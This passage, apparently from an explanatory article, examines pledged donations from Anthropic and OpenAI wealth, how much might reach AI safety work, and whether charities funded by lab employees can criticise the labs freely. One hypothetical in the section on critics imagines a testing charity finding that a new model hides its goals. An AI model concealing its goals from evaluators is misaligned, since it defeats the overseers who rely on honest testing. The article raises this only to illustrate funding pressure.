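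Employees will be able to give away most of their shares from spring 2027, and some gifts will then go into donor-advised funds, which are accounts run by a charity. Donors get the tax deduction immediately and recommend grants later. The law sets no deadline for the grants, so money can count as donated for years before a working charity receives any of it.

The OpenAI Foundation already owns its shares, which were worth close to $200 billion in September 2026. In October 2025 it promised $25 billion for health research and for what it calls AI resilience, meaning protection against AI's risks, but it didn't say how it would divide the money or how long it would take to spend it. At the $1 billion a year it now plans, spending the full amount would take 25 years. In December 2025 it awarded $40.5 million to 208 US nonprofits.

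| Source | Value | Transferred | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic co-founders' pledge | $112 billion | Not yet, and the founders can withdraw it | Nothing reported by late November 2026 |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | Yes, to a company Anthropic owns | No timetable |
| Anthropic employees' pledges | About $20 billion | Mostly not before spring 2027 | Depends partly on donor-advised funds |
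| Anthropic's match | About $46 billion | Shares reserved for it | Follows the employees' gifts |
| OpenAI Foundation's promise | $25 billion | The foundation owns the shares that would pay for it | At least $40.5 million in grants so far |

The Anthropic figures total about $248 billion at the listing price of $83. Canelakes puts the total without the founders' pledge at roughly $136 billion at that price, and found that it had fallen from $156 billion to $144 billion within two trading days of the listing.

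Anthropic itself has also promised smaller sums, which it will presumably pay mostly in cash. In November it pledged $50 million for nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area. The first $500,000 went to a food bank, a winter shelter, a firefighters' toy programme and GLIDE, a local charity. It has also committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs, and $150 million to a fellowship that helps nonprofits use AI.

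### How much is meant for AI safety

Nobody has announced what share of this money will go to AI safety, and the largest sums either have other stated uses or have no stated use. Anthropic says its safety research will stay inside the company because it has commercial value. The company's main example of what the Public Benefit Fund might do is help workers whom AI leaves worse off.

Anthropic has given $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, which campaigns for safeguards on AI. This is the clearest recent gift to a safety cause, though Canelakes classes it as policy spending rather than charity. The money went to political advocacy, which MIRI and other research charities can do only within limits.

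Anthropic's employees may give more to safety than the company does, since safety is why many of them joined. Faisal lists AI safety research among the likely recipients, along with global health, GiveWell and Longview. Animal charities also hope to receive donations. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has been stockpiling mobile phones so that it can pay many more people if donations rise.

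Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that the wealth created by leading US AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. Even one percent of that, $370 million, would transform the field, as it could fund 46 organisations with MIRI's 2026 budget. It is less certain that the field could use the money well. Kumar Garg, whose nonprofit matches donors with scientific projects, says that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". Someone has to read the applications, and 46 more organisations of MIRI's size would need several hundred more people who can do the research.

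### Does abundant money favour charities or companies?

Supporters of companies can point out that almost all of this money started as equity. If Anthropic's founders had stayed in charities, they would have earned salaries, and the field would have no $112 billion pledge. Another company founded by safety researchers might produce similar donations for the next generation. This is the view of the Manifund commenter who regretted that successful charity founders have nothing to invest in new projects.

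The Longview employee saw the same fortunes and concluded the opposite, that this may be the easiest time ever to found an ambitious charity. Anthropic's shares are already worth a great deal, regardless of what the next researcher does. Each additional dollar tends to do less good as a field gets richer, because donors fund the best projects first.

The founder in the earlier example left the cause $3.7 million better off, on average, than the nonprofit researcher. If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the field's total funding, a tenfold increase in funding would mean that $3.7 million does only as much good as $370,000 does today. The nonprofit researcher would then need to produce only a tenth as much extra value for the nonprofit to be the better choice. More funding would also push up nonprofit salaries, as charities compete for the same people.

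The Longview argument seems stronger the more of the pledged money arrives and goes to AI safety. Donors can revoke their pledges, so a researcher who leaves a company in 2026 because of them is taking a risk. The pledges also depend on one company's share price. Charities wanted a broad base of donors after FTX, and about 2,600 Anthropic employees have promised gifts, but all of them would have far less to give if Anthropic's shares fell by 80 percent. So would the founders, the Public Benefit Fund and perhaps Moskovitz's nonprofit. A charity can protect itself by selling donated shares as soon as it receives them and keeping the cash.

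### Critics who live on lab money

Charities that depend on AI fortunes may also find it harder to criticise the companies that produced those fortunes. Suppose a testing charity spends $8 million a year and gets half of it from Anthropic's staff. It finds that Anthropic's newest model hides its goals, and publishing this could cut the share price by 10 percent. The staff who donate would then lose part of their savings and part of what they had planned to give. Refusing fees, as METR does, would not protect a charity from this pressure, because the money would arrive as donations.

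Such a charity may become more cautious even if nobody threatens it. Its director may decide to check the result for another month or describe it more gently. People who move between funders and labs can further weaken the separation between them. Karnofsky, who once judged charities for GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, is married to Daniela Amodei and joined Anthropic in 2025. Researchers at a charity that hopes for grants from his former colleagues might consider these ties before criticising Anthropic, even if those colleagues would not mind.

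MIRI's case suggests that lab money doesn't always discourage criticism. The $1.6 million match in its 2025 fundraiser came from a fund financed mainly by Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first investment round, yet MIRI wants to stop Anthropic's main business. But Tallinn has supported MIRI since before Anthropic existed, and a newly rich lab employee may be less tolerant. Nobody can count the criticisms that charities decided not to publish, either.

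A charity funded by Anthropic's employees could lose credibility even if it speaks freely. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) describes sharp criticism of effective altruism from the Trump White House, and a former official has mocked Anthropic's staff for their views on charity. Officials who distrust Anthropic could dismiss a safety report because its employees had paid for it, while critics on the other side might dismiss the report as too kind to the company.

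A charity can limit the problem by publishing its donors' names and capping the share of its income that comes from any one lab's staff. A 20 percent cap would let the charity in the example accept $1.6 million a year from Anthropic's employees and leave it to raise the other $6.4 million elsewhere. For comparison, MIRI's appeal to the public, its first in six years, raised $1.8 million before matching funds were added.
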